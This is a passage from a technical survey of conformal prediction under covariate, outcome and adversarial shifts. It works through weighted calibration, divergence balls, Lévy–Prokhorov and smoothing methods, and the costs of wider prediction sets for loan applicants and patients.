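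Suppose that, in the first section's example with nine calibration patients and a target of 80%, the new hospital has twice the share of patients over 65, so they have w = 2 and younger patients have w = 0.5. The fourth, seventh and eighth smallest scores belong to patients over 65, and the nine weights add up to 9. For a younger new patient, adding their own weight brings the total to 9.5. The accumulated weight must reach 80% of that, or 7.6, which it first does at the eighth smallest score, so the threshold is 0.62. For an older new patient, the total is 11 and the accumulated weight must reach 8.8, so the threshold is the largest score, 0.91.

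The clinic can estimate w without any new diagnoses. It pools old and new records and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a record x probability p(x) of being new, then p(x)/(1 − p(x)) is proportional to w(x), and the constant cancels in the formula.

Weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the quantile. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old population and 1% of the new one. Its members get a weight of about 21, so in bounds based on the largest weight, the effective calibration set is 21 times smaller. Pournaderi proves that, for a 95% target, the reduction depends mainly on the average weight among the 5% of new patients with the largest weights, which is 5.2 here.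 A thousand calibration cases are then worth roughly 190 unweighted ones, rather than the 48 implied by the largest weight. Weighting can't help with patients the old data could never include, such as children at a clinic that treated only adults.

### Adding a ball for the outcomes

Ai and Ren combine the weights with a ball that covers only the outcome shift:

1. Train the model on half of the old cases. Train the classifier on the same half together with half of the new patients' features.
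2. Compute the scores of the remaining old cases and weight them as above.
3. For each patient in the other half of the new group, take the weighted quantile at the raised level g⁻¹(1 − α) instead of 1 − α.

Swapping the roles of the two halves of the new group then gives prediction sets for everyone. As with the joint ball, g(β) is the lowest coverage possible after a shift within ρ when the original coverage is β.

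Coverage is at least 1 − α if the weights are correct, the old and new cases are independent draws, and the divergence between the new and old distributions of Y given X = x is at most ρ for almost every x. The covariate shift can be of any size, as long as the old data could have contained every kind of new patient.

The proof starts with patients with the same features. If a share β(x) of them would be covered without an outcome shift, at least a share g(β(x)) is covered with the shift. Because g is convex, the average of g(β(x)) over the new patients is at least g of the average β(x). The weighted quantile ensures that the average β(x) is at least g⁻¹(1 − α), so coverage is at least 1 − α.

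Ai and Ren's condition can be weakened. Their method in effect centres the ball on the reweighted population instead of the old one, and the divergence from that centre is the average outcome divergence over the new patients. It is therefore enough for this average to be at most ρ, even if outcomes shift more for some patients.

In the nine-patient example, a chi-squared radius of 0.01, again with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², raises the level from 0.80 to 0.85. The younger patient's threshold is still 0.62. The older patient's prediction set includes every diagnosis, because the calibration cases hold only 9/11, or 82%, of the weight, which is below the new level.

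When ρ = 0, the level is not raised, and the method is weighted conformal prediction. If the features do not shift, every weight is 1/(n + 1), and the threshold is the same as in the corrected joint-ball method of Cauchois and colleagues. In that case, the prediction sets also protect against joint shifts within ρ.

The guarantee of 1 − α requires g(1) ≥ 1 − α. For total variation, g(1) = 1 − ρ, so ρ must be at most α, as with the joint ball, not 2α as Ai and Ren state. But the limit now applies only to the outcome shift, so the minority's growth does not count toward it. That growth, a total variation distance of 0.4, would have made the joint ball useless for any reasonable target.

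### When the weights are estimates

An imperfect classifier gives weights ŵ that describe a slightly different population from the real one. Ai and Ren show that coverage is then at least

1 − α − g′ · ½E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

where ŵ is scaled to average 1 over the old patients and g′ is the slope of g at the raised level. Half the average error is the total variation distance between the population that the weights describe and the real one. With a 90% target and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the slope is 1.25 at ρ = 0.01 and 2.7 at ρ = 0.1. A distance of 0.04 therefore costs up to 5 percentage points at the smaller radius and 11 at the larger.

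With many features, such errors can be large. Ai and Ren therefore offer a variant with a second model, m̂(x; t), which predicts the probability that a patient with features x has a score of at most t. To estimate coverage at threshold t, the clinic averages m̂ over the new patients. It then adds the weighted average, over the calibration cases, of the difference between the outcome (1 if the score was at most t, otherwise 0) and m̂'s prediction. These differences average out to zero if m̂ is right, whatever the weights, and they correct the mistakes in m̂ if the weights are right. The remaining error is at most the product of the two models' errors, so the estimate is good if either model is.

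Their theorem does not quite express this, because it measures the error of m̂ against the observed outcome rather than the true probability, and even a perfect forecast differs from a yes-or-no outcome. The proof still works if the true probability replaces the outcome, because the weights depend only on the features.

The theorem also subtracts a term for sampling error. With weights of up to five times the average and 1,000 old and 1,000 new cases, this term is 0.63 before it is multiplied by the slope. The theorem therefore explains why the variant should work in large samples, but it does not guarantee coverage in samples of ordinary size.

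### Simulations with a known shift

Ai and Ren simulated data with 50 features and a numeric label, and aimed for 90% coverage. They shifted the means of two features by η in opposite directions. They also raised the share of cases with large errors from 6.3% to 10%, which gives an outcome divergence of 0.01. They set the joint-ball method's radius to ρ plus the estimated divergence of the features. The table shows what the true divergences imply at ρ = 0.01.

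| Mean shift η | Divergence of the features | Joint radius | Level for the joint ball | Calibration cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.949 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.997 | 338 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99994 | about 17,200 |

The simulation had 1,000 calibration cases, far fewer than the joint ball needs at the largest shift. Ai and Ren report that its intervals were often infinitely long and that its coverage was well above the target. Their own methods use a level of 0.937 in all three rows. With a perfect model this gives an interval 3.7 units long, whereas Ai and Ren plotted infinite intervals as if they were 17 units long. Both of their methods had almost exactly 90% coverage at ρ = 0.01 and stayed reasonably close to it at the larger radii they tried, up to 0.025. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction fell short of the target because neither allows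 for an outcome shift.

Coverage was exactly 90% because the simulated outcome shift multiplies the frequency of all large errors by one constant, which is the most harmful shift possible at that radius. Coverage would have been higher under a less harmful shift of the same radius.

The simulation also provides little evidence about the benefit of weighting. The true errors had the same distribution whatever the features, so apart from the model's mistakes, the covariate shift hardly affected coverage. Raising the level to 0.937 without weights would probably have worked about as well. The gain over the joint ball came from not having to allow for the covariate shift.

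### Hidden confounding and two real shifts

Ai and Ren's first application concerns the effect of a treatment. Nobody observes the outcome an untreated person would have had under treatment, so an analyst must calibrate on treated people. The two groups differ in their features, and the weights correct for this difference. Confounding by a hidden factor, such as motivation, acts as an outcome shift.

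The radius ρ limits how strong the confounding can be. For people with the same features, one takes the ratio of the odds of treatment with and without knowledge of the hidden factor, applies f to it and averages the result. If this average is at most ρ, so is the divergence between the treated and untreated people's outcomes under treatment. An older approach limits the odds ratio for every person, whereas limiting the average allows the hidden factor to strongly affect the odds of treatment for a few people.

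If the target is everyone rather than only the untreated, the outcome shift is smaller, because some of the target population was treated. Where 60% of people with given features get the treatment, the shift is at most 0.4ρ. An interval for the treatment effect requires one interval for the outcome with treatment and one for the outcome without it. To cover the effect with 90% probability, the analyst can construct each interval with 95% coverage.

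The test used data on 10,391 students, of whom 3,384 had received a lesson encouraging them to believe that ability can grow. Ai and Ren generated the outcomes from a fitted model because they could not otherwise check the predictions for untreated students. They created confounding by hiding two features.

The second application predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. It used data from New York for calibration and from South Dakota for testing, with 2,000 people from each state per run. The third predicted how willing people were to share headlines about COVID-19. It used 811 participants from an original study for training and calibration, and 1,583 from a replication for testing.

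The results were similar in all three applications. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction covered less than the 80% target. Weighting helped in the income and headline data, but not enough, which suggests that outcomes had shifted as well. The joint ball covered far more than 80%, and some of its intervals in the headline data were infinite. Both of Ai and Ren's methods covered roughly 80% for a wide range of radii and gave much smaller sets than the joint ball.

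These tests show that suitable radii exist, but not that an analyst would have found them, because Ai and Ren tried values of ρ up to 0.04 and evaluated each on labelled test data. The choice of ρ matters, since the level rises from 0.84 at ρ = 0.005 to 0.90 at ρ = 0.04. If the clinic sets ρ too low, it loses protection against outcome shifts that the joint ball, with its much larger radius, might have included.

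### Mixtures of known populations

A hospital group may have labelled cases from each of its hospitals and open a new branch that serves a mixture of the same populations in unknown proportions. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, calibrate separately on each hospital and give a new patient every label that appears in at least one of the resulting sets. If the patient comes from hospital 3's population, the combined set contains the true label at least as often as hospital 3's own set does, so its coverage is at least 1 − α. Coverage for a mixture is a weighted average of the coverage for each population, so it is also at least 1 − α. The method needs no radius, no unlabelled data and no knowledge of which population the patient comes from.

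The combined sets can be large if the hospitals' sets overlap little. Yang and Jin therefore derive the smallest sets that reach the target for every source at given features. Each set contains the labels for which a weighted sum of the sources' probabilities is high enough, and only the sources that are hardest to cover at those features get positive weight. Yang and Jin estimate this sum and use its negative as a single score for all sources, so the combined set is the one with the highest of the sources' thresholds.

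In simulations with three sources, six labels and a 90% coverage target, the learned score produced sets 34% smaller than those from combining standard sets, and intervals for a numeric label were about 22% narrower. Yang and Jin also predicted wealth from satellite images of urban and rural areas. Calibrating on only one type of area gave coverage as low as about 60%, while their method's coverage stayed close to 90% even on the type it covered worse.

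This guarantee does not extend to a branch whose patients differ from every mixture of the existing hospitals' patients. *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* (Zou and Liu, 2024) protects against some of these cases with an f-divergence ball around every mixture. When the score distributions are known exactly, its threshold is the highest of the hospitals' quantiles at level g⁻¹(1 − α). If ρ = 0 and all hospitals use the same score, this threshold gives the same set as combining the hospitals' sets.

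A ball around the pooled data would be a poor substitute. If a hospital supplies a share λ of the pool, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pool can be as large as log(1/λ), or 2.3 for one of ten equal hospitals. A smaller ball might not even protect the hospitals that supplied the data. (Zou and Liu say it always leaves one out, but this is true only if the hospitals' data do not overlap.)

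For finite samples, Zou and Liu raise the level further to allow for errors in every hospital's estimated score distribution. With two hospitals of 1,000 cases each, a 90% target and a total variation radius of 0.02, the best version of their correction uses a level of about 0.982. Applying the rank argument to each hospital separately and taking the highest threshold gives the same guarantee with a level of only 0.92.

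Zou and Liu tested the method only on simulated data, where it kept its coverage and ordinary calibration did not. They explain that they did not know how to set ρ for real datasets.

### Shifts from a chosen family

A clinic with no separate source populations may still be able to describe the changes it expects, such as a different age mix. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) let the analyst choose a finite set of functions of the features, for example one that is 1 for patients over 65 and 0 for others. Their prediction sets have at least 1 − α coverage under every covariate shift whose likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of these functions. If the functions mark groups, coverage holds within every group, even if the groups overlap.

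Instead of one threshold for everybody, the method fits a threshold that is itself a weighted sum of the chosen functions. It uses quantile regression, which penalises a threshold that is too low by 1 − α per unit and one that is too high by α per unit. At the best fit, a small change along any chosen function f cannot reduce the penalty. Apart from cases exactly at the threshold, this means that

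sum over cases of f(Xᵢ) × (covertᵢ − (1 − α)) = 0,

where covertᵢ is 1 if the score is at most the threshold and 0 otherwise. Coverage is therefore right after weighting the cases by f. To extend this to the new patient, the method includes the patient in the fit with each candidate label in turn and keeps the labels whose scores do not exceed the fitted threshold.

More functions protect against more shifts but can make the prediction sets too large. With 650 calibration cases and five groups, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of the population could be up to 7.7 percentage points above the target. With more functions than cases, the fit can match every score exactly, and the sets become uninformative. For very flexible families, Gibbs and colleagues therefore limit the fit and estimate how much each shift would reduce coverage.

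They tested the method on violent crime rates in American communities, with 650 communities for calibration and a target of 90% coverage. When they gave more weight to communities with a higher share of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents, the method reached 90% in all four cases, while ordinary calibration reached it only when the communities were not reweighted. For shifts in age and income, which they did not require the method to cover exactly, it gave too little coverage in older communities and too much in richer ones.

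Outcome shifts remain unprotected, because the functions depend only on the features. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, allow functions of both features and label, so the family can include, say, a disease becoming more common among older patients. A single regression on the calibration data gives a threshold for each combination of features and label. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, coverage differs from 1 − α by at most

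B × (C√(d/n) + d/n + max(α, 1 − α)√(2 log(4/δ)/n)),

where B is the largest likelihood ratio and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Even without the term that contains C, the bound is 14 percentage points for 10 functions, 10,000 cases, B = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

Bairaktari and colleagues tested their method on classifying online comments as toxic or not, with 16 overlapping groups defined by the label and the people a comment mentioned. With more than about 500 calibration comments per group, their method had the smallest average deviation from the target coverage of the methods compared. With 250 per group, calibrating separately for each of the two labels did better.

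Even when the functions include the label, the analyst still has to anticipate the shift. If a disease becomes more common among patients with a particular test result, and none of the chosen functions combines that result with the diagnosis, the guarantee does not apply. An f-divergence ball would still cover this shift if the shift were small enough.

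## How feature manipulation relates to divergence balls

If every applicant overstates their income by $50, very little has changed, but the f-divergence between the old and new income distributions can be infinite. An f-divergence compares how likely each value is before and after a shift and ignores how far apart the values are. Distance matters to people who manipulate their features, because larger changes are harder to make. A shift can therefore be small in distance but large in f-divergence, or the reverse.

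### Distance and likelihood

Suppose applicants report their income in whole hundreds of dollars, and then everyone adds $50. Every new value ends in 50, so it had probability zero before the change. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences are then infinite, and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. If income has a smooth density, a similar shift can produce a small divergence. For example, shifting a standard normal distribution by 0.2 gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.02, a chi-squared divergence of about 0.02 and a total variation distance of 0.08.

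Conversely, a small divergence can involve large distances. If patients over 65 grow from 10% to 12% of a clinic's patients, the chi-squared divergence is only 0.002. But turning the original population into the new one by altering individual patients would require making 2% of all patients older, many by decades. A method that allows every patient a small change does not cover this shift.

Coverage depends on the divergence of the scores, which can be finite even when the divergence of the features is infinite, for example if an extra $50 rarely changes the model's prediction. However, manipulation can also push scores beyond their old range.

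### Several thresholds for one population

Suppose the scores of true labels are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the target coverage is 90%, and a random fifth of people can raise their scores by 0.2. Ignoring sampling error, ordinary calibration gives a threshold of 0.90. After the manipulation, coverage is 90% for people who cannot raise their scores and 70% for those who can, or 86% overall.

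| What the analyst assumes | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0.90 | 86% |
| A random fifth raise their score by 0.2 (strategic calibration) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Total variation between old and new scores is at most 0.04 | 0.94 | 90% |
| Chi-squared divergence is at most 0.1 | 0.973 | 93% |
| Everybody raises their score by 0.2 | 1.10 | 98% |
| A fifth of people change arbitrarily (total variation of 0.2) | infinite | 100% |

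Strategic calibration and the total variation ball agree because the manipulation lifts exactly 4% of people past any threshold between 0.2 and 1. To get the radius of 0.04, the analyst has to multiply the share of people who move by how far they move. An analyst who knows only how far people can move gets a threshold of 1.10, and one who knows only how many can move has to return every label.

The chi-squared divergence between the old and new scores is infinite, because 4% of people now score above 1 and nobody did before, so the theorem does not cover these scores. To apply the theorem, we can record every score above 0.98 as 0.98, which reduces the divergence to 0.044. This does not change the prediction sets, because their threshold of 0.973 is below 0.98.

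Capping the scores does not help when too many of them leave the old range. If everybody raises their score by 0.2, a fifth of people score above 1, the old maximum. The threshold from an f-divergence ball is a quantile of the old scores, so it is either at most 1 or infinite. The analyst therefore either covers at most 80% of people or returns every label.

The results also depend on who moves. Suppose the fifth who can move are those with scores between 0.7 and 0.9, so that adding 0.2 can take them past the ordinary threshold. A threshold of 0.94 then covers only 78% of people. The total variation distance is now 0.2, and a ball of that radius gives vacuous sets. Strategic calibration that models the correct group as moving gives a threshold of 1.00 and covers 90%.

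### Small moves for everyone and large moves for a few

Aolaritei and colleagues combine the two kinds of change in what they call a Lévy–Prokhorov ball. It contains every distribution that one can reach from the old one in two steps:

1. Move each case by a distance of at most ε.
2. Replace up to a fraction ρ of the cases with any others.

A Lévy–Prokhorov ball with parameters ε and ρ is a total variation ball when ε = 0 and an ∞-Wasserstein ball when ρ = 0. The ∞-Wasserstein ball limits how far any case may move. The moves can depend on the case and its label, so the ball includes deliberate manipulation. It also includes distributions with values that never appeared in the old data.

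To get from cases to scores, one needs a constant k such that moving a case by a distance d changes its score by at most kd. The scores then lie in a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with kε in place of ε and the same ρ. The worst-case quantile is

(1 − α + ρ) quantile of the old scores + kε.

The small moves can raise every score by kε, so the threshold rises by that amount. The replaced cases may all score above the threshold, so the quantile level must also rise by ρ. Some distributions in the ball come arbitrarily close to this limit, so no lower threshold would guarantee coverage for the whole ball. As with total variation alone, the sets become vacuous once ρ reaches α.

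In the example with a random fifth, allowing small moves brings no benefit. If the ball allows every score to rise by ε, ρ can fall to 0.04 − 0.2ε, but the threshold becomes 0.94 + 0.8ε, which is lowest at ε = 0. Allowing small moves helps when nearly every score changes slightly. If the model rounds its scores to two decimals and every score rises by 0.005, the total variation distance is 1, but using the Lévy–Prokhorov ball raises the threshold by only 0.005.

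The weakness of this approach is that a suitable k can be hard to find. A model built from decision trees can change its prediction abruptly, in which case no finite k exists. For neural networks a finite k may exist, but Aolaritei and colleagues found that estimates of it gave a rather loose bound, because the steepest change may occur far from any real data. They used k = 2 in their experiments and report that this was enough to keep coverage valid in all of them, but the theorem does not guarantee coverage with a value chosen this way.

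They first tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet), with a 90% target. They added random noise between −u and u to every pixel value and replaced a fraction p of the labels with neighbouring ones. They set ρ = p and ε = 2u on the scores. The settings ranged from the mildest, with u = 0.25 and p = 1%, to the harshest, with u = 1 and p = 5%.

Ordinary calibration lost more coverage as the changes grew, while the Lévy–Prokhorov method and the chi-squared ball with its hand-tuned radius both stayed valid. The two robust methods gave prediction sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were significantly smaller on MNIST. The test suits the Lévy–Prokhorov method, since each corruption corresponds to one of its two parameters. It is also much milder than manipulation, because the noise is random and not chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses.

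A more realistic test used iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Aolaritei and colleagues calibrated on images from cameras that the model had seen in training and tested on images with different camera positions and recording dates. They tried values of ε up to 2 and of ρ up to 0.02. The score was the negative logarithm of the model's probability, so ε = 2 lets in labels about seven times less probable than before. The pairs of ε and ρ that gave exactly 90% coverage produced prediction sets of roughly 7 out of 182 classes. They found these pairs by measuring coverage on labelled test images and left estimating ε and ρ in advance to future work.

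### Raising the level or adding to the threshold

An analyst can make a threshold safer by taking a higher quantile or by adding a fixed margin to the score. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (August 2026) compares the two. The density of scores near the threshold determines how large a margin matches a given increase in the quantile level. If the density is f, raising the level by 0.04 raises the threshold by about 0.04/f, so a small increase in the level can raise the threshold a lot where scores are sparse.

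The study also strengthens the guarantee of Aolaritei and colleagues, which holds on average over calibration sets. It raises the level by a further √(log(1/δ)/2n) so that coverage holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. With n = 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, this adds 0.034.

The researchers calibrated an image classifier on 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs and tested it on 49,000 photographs corrupted with noise, motion blur or fog, at five levels of severity. With noise, the coverage of ordinary calibration fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the harshest. The table shows the results for the mildest motion blur.

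| Method | Level | Added to the score | Average coverage | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 0.900 | 0 | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, on average | 0.922 | 0.002 | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, for most calibration sets | 0.954 | 0.002 | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 |
| ∞-Wasserstein, for most calibration sets | 0.934 | 0.008 | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 |

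The ∞-Wasserstein method produced smaller sets than the Lévy–Prokhorov method with the same kind of guarantee, but it returned all 1,000 labels in 3% of trials. The score was one minus the model's probability for a label, so it cannot exceed 1. With a threshold of 0.990, a label needs a probability of at least 1%, so at most 100 labels can qualify. Adding 0.008 to the threshold lowers the requirement to 0.2%, so up to 500 can qualify, and if 0.010 is added, every label qualifies. Set size therefore grew much faster with the added margin than with ρ in experiments that varied both.

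The choice of margin and ρ mattered less when the score had no upper limit. The same study predicted where vehicles would be in six seconds, calibrating on vehicles driving straight and testing on turning ones. Ordinary calibration gave a radius of 20 metres, which covered only 67% of the turning vehicles. Every combination of margin and ρ that reached 90% average coverage gave a radius of 30 to 31 metres.

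Neither set of parameters protected against shifts much larger than those it allowed for. On the corrupted images, the Lévy–Prokhorov method with the stricter guarantee met that guarantee at the two mildest severity levels for all three types of corruption, but coverage fell as severity increased.

### Attackers with a limited range

Research on adversarial attacks assumes that an attacker can move each input up to a distance r in any direction to make the model fail. The distributions the attacker can produce form the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius r with fixed labels. Strategic calibration against every change up to size r would guarantee coverage, but finding a neural network's largest score within that distance is hard. A search may miss that score, and the threshold would then be too low.

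Randomised smoothing avoids the search by adding normally distributed noise to the input before the model sees it. The noise turns a small distance into a small divergence, as in the earlier example of a shifted normal distribution. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the model gives some answer with probability β over the noise, then after the attacker has moved the input by r, that probability is still at least

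Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With β = 0.9 and r/σ = 0.5, the bound is 0.78. It holds for any model, including one whose predictions jump.

The first methods of this kind averaged the score over many noisy copies of each input and bounded how far an attacker could move the average. They needed about 10,000 copies to produce reasonably small sets, and later work reduced this to around 200. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) uses a single copy. The method adds noise once to each calibration input and each new input, then calibrates as usual at a higher level. For a 90% target and r/σ = 0.5, the level is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5) = 0.963.

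The proof resembles the one for f-divergence balls. The bound applies to each person's probability of coverage over the noise, and it also applies to the average because it is convex in that probability. The bound is tighter than one from a divergence ball because it uses the exact distribution of the noise. At r/σ = 0.5, the total variation distance between the noisy inputs before and after the attack is 0.20, so a total variation ball would give vacuous sets for a 90% target.

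On ImageNet, the single-copy method produced sets of about the same size as an earlier method with 64 to 128 copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that, with a large model, 5,000 images take under three minutes with one copy and almost six hours with 128. However, the single-copy prediction set varies more with the noise, so the same image can get different sets on different runs. The guarantee also averages over the noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it, and one who can resubmit an input until the noise is favourable might too. More noise (a larger σ) lowers the required level but also makes the input harder to classify.

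### Attacking the calibration data

A simpler defence is to run an attack on the calibration data and calibrate on the resulting scores. Qian and Xing's *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025, accepted at ICML 2026) studies what happens when the real attack is weaker or stronger than the simulated one. If the two attacks use the same procedure and strength, the attacked calibration and test cases are exchangeable, and the usual coverage guarantee holds.

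The experiments tested two kinds of neural network on four image collections, with a 90% coverage target. The calibration attack changed each pixel value by up to 8 or 16 of its 255 levels. Coverage rose with the strength of the calibration attack and fell with the strength of the test attack, when the other was held fixed. It stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of test attack strengths. The theory predicts that a stronger calibration attack moves this range without changing its length, but in the experiments the range also widened. The theory is an approximation for small attacks, which may explain the difference.

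Training the model on attacked images made the prediction sets substantially smaller, much as retraining did in Csillag and colleagues' experiments. Qian and Xing also give a proof that the sets shrink, but it relies on two inequalities that are both reversed. The errors cancel, so the conclusion still fits the experiments.

The main limitation is that the attack takes a single step in the direction that most increases the model's loss. A more thorough attacker could find a worse change of the same size, and coverage would then drop below what the calibration suggests. The choice of distance also matters, because a guarantee for small Euclidean changes does not cover an attack that shifts every pixel value by several levels. Qian and Xing report that an earlier smoothing method lost coverage in preliminary trials against changes of 8 levels per pixel value. In the small images they used,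 a change of 8 levels in every value has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about seven times the radius of 0.25 that Zargarbashi and colleagues used on ImageNet.

### How a strategic person differs from an attacker

A strategic applicant wants a particular result, whereas an attacker wants the prediction set to miss the true label, whatever it is. Someone who will repay a loan has no reason to look like a defaulter, so a lender who protects against that possibility gets larger prediction sets without any benefit.

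In the example with nine loan applicants, the manipulation raised the true label's score by up to 0.30, and only for defaulters. Strategic calibration gave a threshold of 0.65. An attacker of the same strength could raise all nine scores by 0.30, so the threshold would have to be 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. Applicants would then need a predicted default probability below 0.25, instead of 0.35, to get a prediction set containing only "repay".

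Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured a similar loss of accuracy in image classifiers. They describe an attacker as a strategic opponent who gains from every error, the worst case over all possible goals. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a classifier trained to resist such an attacker had 79.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.5% under attack, while one trained normally had 93.1% on unaltered images. When the opponent gained from only one wrong label for each true label, accuracy averaged 69.9%.

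Ehrenberg and colleagues train the classifier against a set of goals an opponent might plausibly have, such as a seller's wish to make products look better but never worse. If the set leaves out the opponent's real goal, the classifier loses some of its protection. They found this risk reasonable and often manageable in their experiments, which did not involve prediction sets.

A strategic applicant also weighs the cost of each change against its benefit, whereas an attacker can make any change up to size r at no cost and none beyond it. If a loan is worth at most u to an applicant and a change of size d costs cd², no rational applicant moves farther than √(u/c). For a loan worth $900 and c = $100, the limit is 3 units. Protecting against every change up to that size covers all rational responses, including responses to the threshold, which otherwise need separate treatment. But if the loan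 becomes four times as valuable, applicants may move twice as far, and a radius chosen for the old value no longer protects the lender.

The distance also has to reflect how hard each feature is to change. Ordinary Euclidean distance treats a one-unit change in any feature the same, but an applicant may be able to open an account in an afternoon and cannot change their age. A ball large enough to cover changes to the easy features therefore also contains many changes that nobody can make.

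### Allowing for errors in the expected manipulation

A lender with a rough idea of how applicants behave can combine the two approaches by placing the Lévy–Prokhorov margins around the expected manipulation instead of the original data. Suppose real scores exceed the largest score in the strategic calibration by at most ε, except for a fraction ρ of applicants who behave entirely differently. The lender then takes the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration maxima and adds ε. Coverage is at least 1 − α by the same argument as before.

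This also helps when the lender expects all applicants to overstate their income by $1,000 but they overstate it by $1,050, the case in which the bound of Csillag and colleagues permitted zero coverage. If the extra $50 changes no score by more than 0.01, adding 0.01 to the threshold restores the full guarantee. If another 3% of applicants behave unpredictably, a lender with a 90% target must also raise the quantile from 90% to 93%.

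## What wider sets cost the people concerned

A robust threshold applies to everyone, so honest applicants and people whose group has not changed get larger sets too. In the earlier example with age slices, protecting the oldest third of patients raised everyone else's coverage from 97.5% to 99%, an increase they did not need.

### How many applicants get both labels

Suppose 1,000 honest applicants ask for a loan. The model gives 650 of them a default probability below 0.25, 110 between 0.25 and 0.35, 80 between 0.35 and 0.45, 60 between 0.45 and 0.55, 40 between 0.55 and 0.65, 30 between 0.65 and 0.75, and 30 above 0.75. The table applies three thresholds from the nine-applicant example.

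| Threshold | "Repays" only | Both labels | "Defaults" only | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (ordinary) | 840 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.65 (strategic) | 760 | 180 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.75 (any attacker) | 650 | 320 | 30 | 0 |

If the lender approves only people whose prediction set contains "repays" alone, it refuses 80 more people under the strategic threshold. Their default probability is about 0.40, so about 48 of them would have repaid. A lender might still want to refuse them if it loses more than one and a half times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, but a coverage target doesn't account for those profits and losses.

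If the lender sends unclear cases to a reviewer, the number of reviews rises from 60 to 180, and to 320 at the highest threshold. The first increase delays 80 applicants who would have been approved automatically. It also helps the 40 who move from "defaults" alone to both labels, since about 16 of them would repay and now have a chance to make their case.

*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* predicts whether patients with lung cancer will respond to treatment, and treats an empty prediction set as if it contained both answers. The researchers chose 80% coverage in advance because a target of 90% or 95% would have left many more patients without a clear prediction.

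### How people use larger sets

When a person makes the final decision, the effect of a larger set on accuracy depends on how well they can choose from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extremes. An expert who always recognises the right label when it is in the set has accuracy equal to the coverage. Someone who picks a label from the set at random has accuracy equal to the coverage divided by the set size, if all sets are equally large. If a robust method raises coverage from 90% with two labels per set to 97% with three, the expert's accuracy rises from 90% to 97%, while the guesser's falls from 45% to 32%.

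*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered trial with 450 members of the public. Participants named an object in a briefly shown photograph, identified the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classified a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw conformal prediction sets, which included the correct label about as often as the three labels did.

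The conformal sets contained 1.7 to 2.5 labels on average. In all three tasks, people who saw these sets were more accurate than people who saw three labels (by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations) and people without help (by 0.8 to 1.0), but they were not consistently faster. On the emotion task, the three labels included the right one 94.4% of the time, so picking one of them at random would have scored 31%. Participants who saw them scored 55.4%, well above guessing but far below the expert.

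A further test on the emotion task used less efficient sets, which averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, but this difference is little more than one standard error, so it is weak evidence on its own. For sets of a given size, people did about equally well in both versions, but the less efficient version produced fewer single-label sets, where accuracy was highest. This suggests that a robust threshold does most harm when it adds a second label to a set that had only one. Part of the pattern reflects the difficulty of the cases, however, because people without help also did worse on those with large sets.

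The sets also did not always make people more accurate than the model. On the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more often than people who saw the conformal sets. Loan officers or doctors might do better than the public, but the trial did not include experts.

Larger sets may be worth having when the data have shifted. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) asked 600 people to label images from 1,000 categories. Some of the images were distorted by blur, snow or frost. For the 20 hard distorted images, the model's first choice was right once, its top ten labels included the right one eight times, and the prediction sets included it 18 times. These sets contained about 30 labels on average for half of the 20 images and 91 for the other half. Prediction sets helped people label distorted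 images, especially when the sets were small, but were no better than simpler displays on easy images.

Some systems require people to choose from the prediction set. According to *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), coverage then determines how often the system misleads an expert, and set size determines how hard the remaining choice is. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) point out that this requirement can harm people who would have been right on their own, and they find a trade-off between this harm and average accuracy. Robust calibration can reduce the harm because a wider set is less likely to exclude the right answer. A set that includes every option also avoids the harm, but it gives the person no help.

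### Equal coverage and unequal benefit

Separate thresholds for each group even out coverage, but they can make the benefits less equal. To raise its coverage, a group that is harder to predict needs larger sets, while the easier group gets smaller ones.

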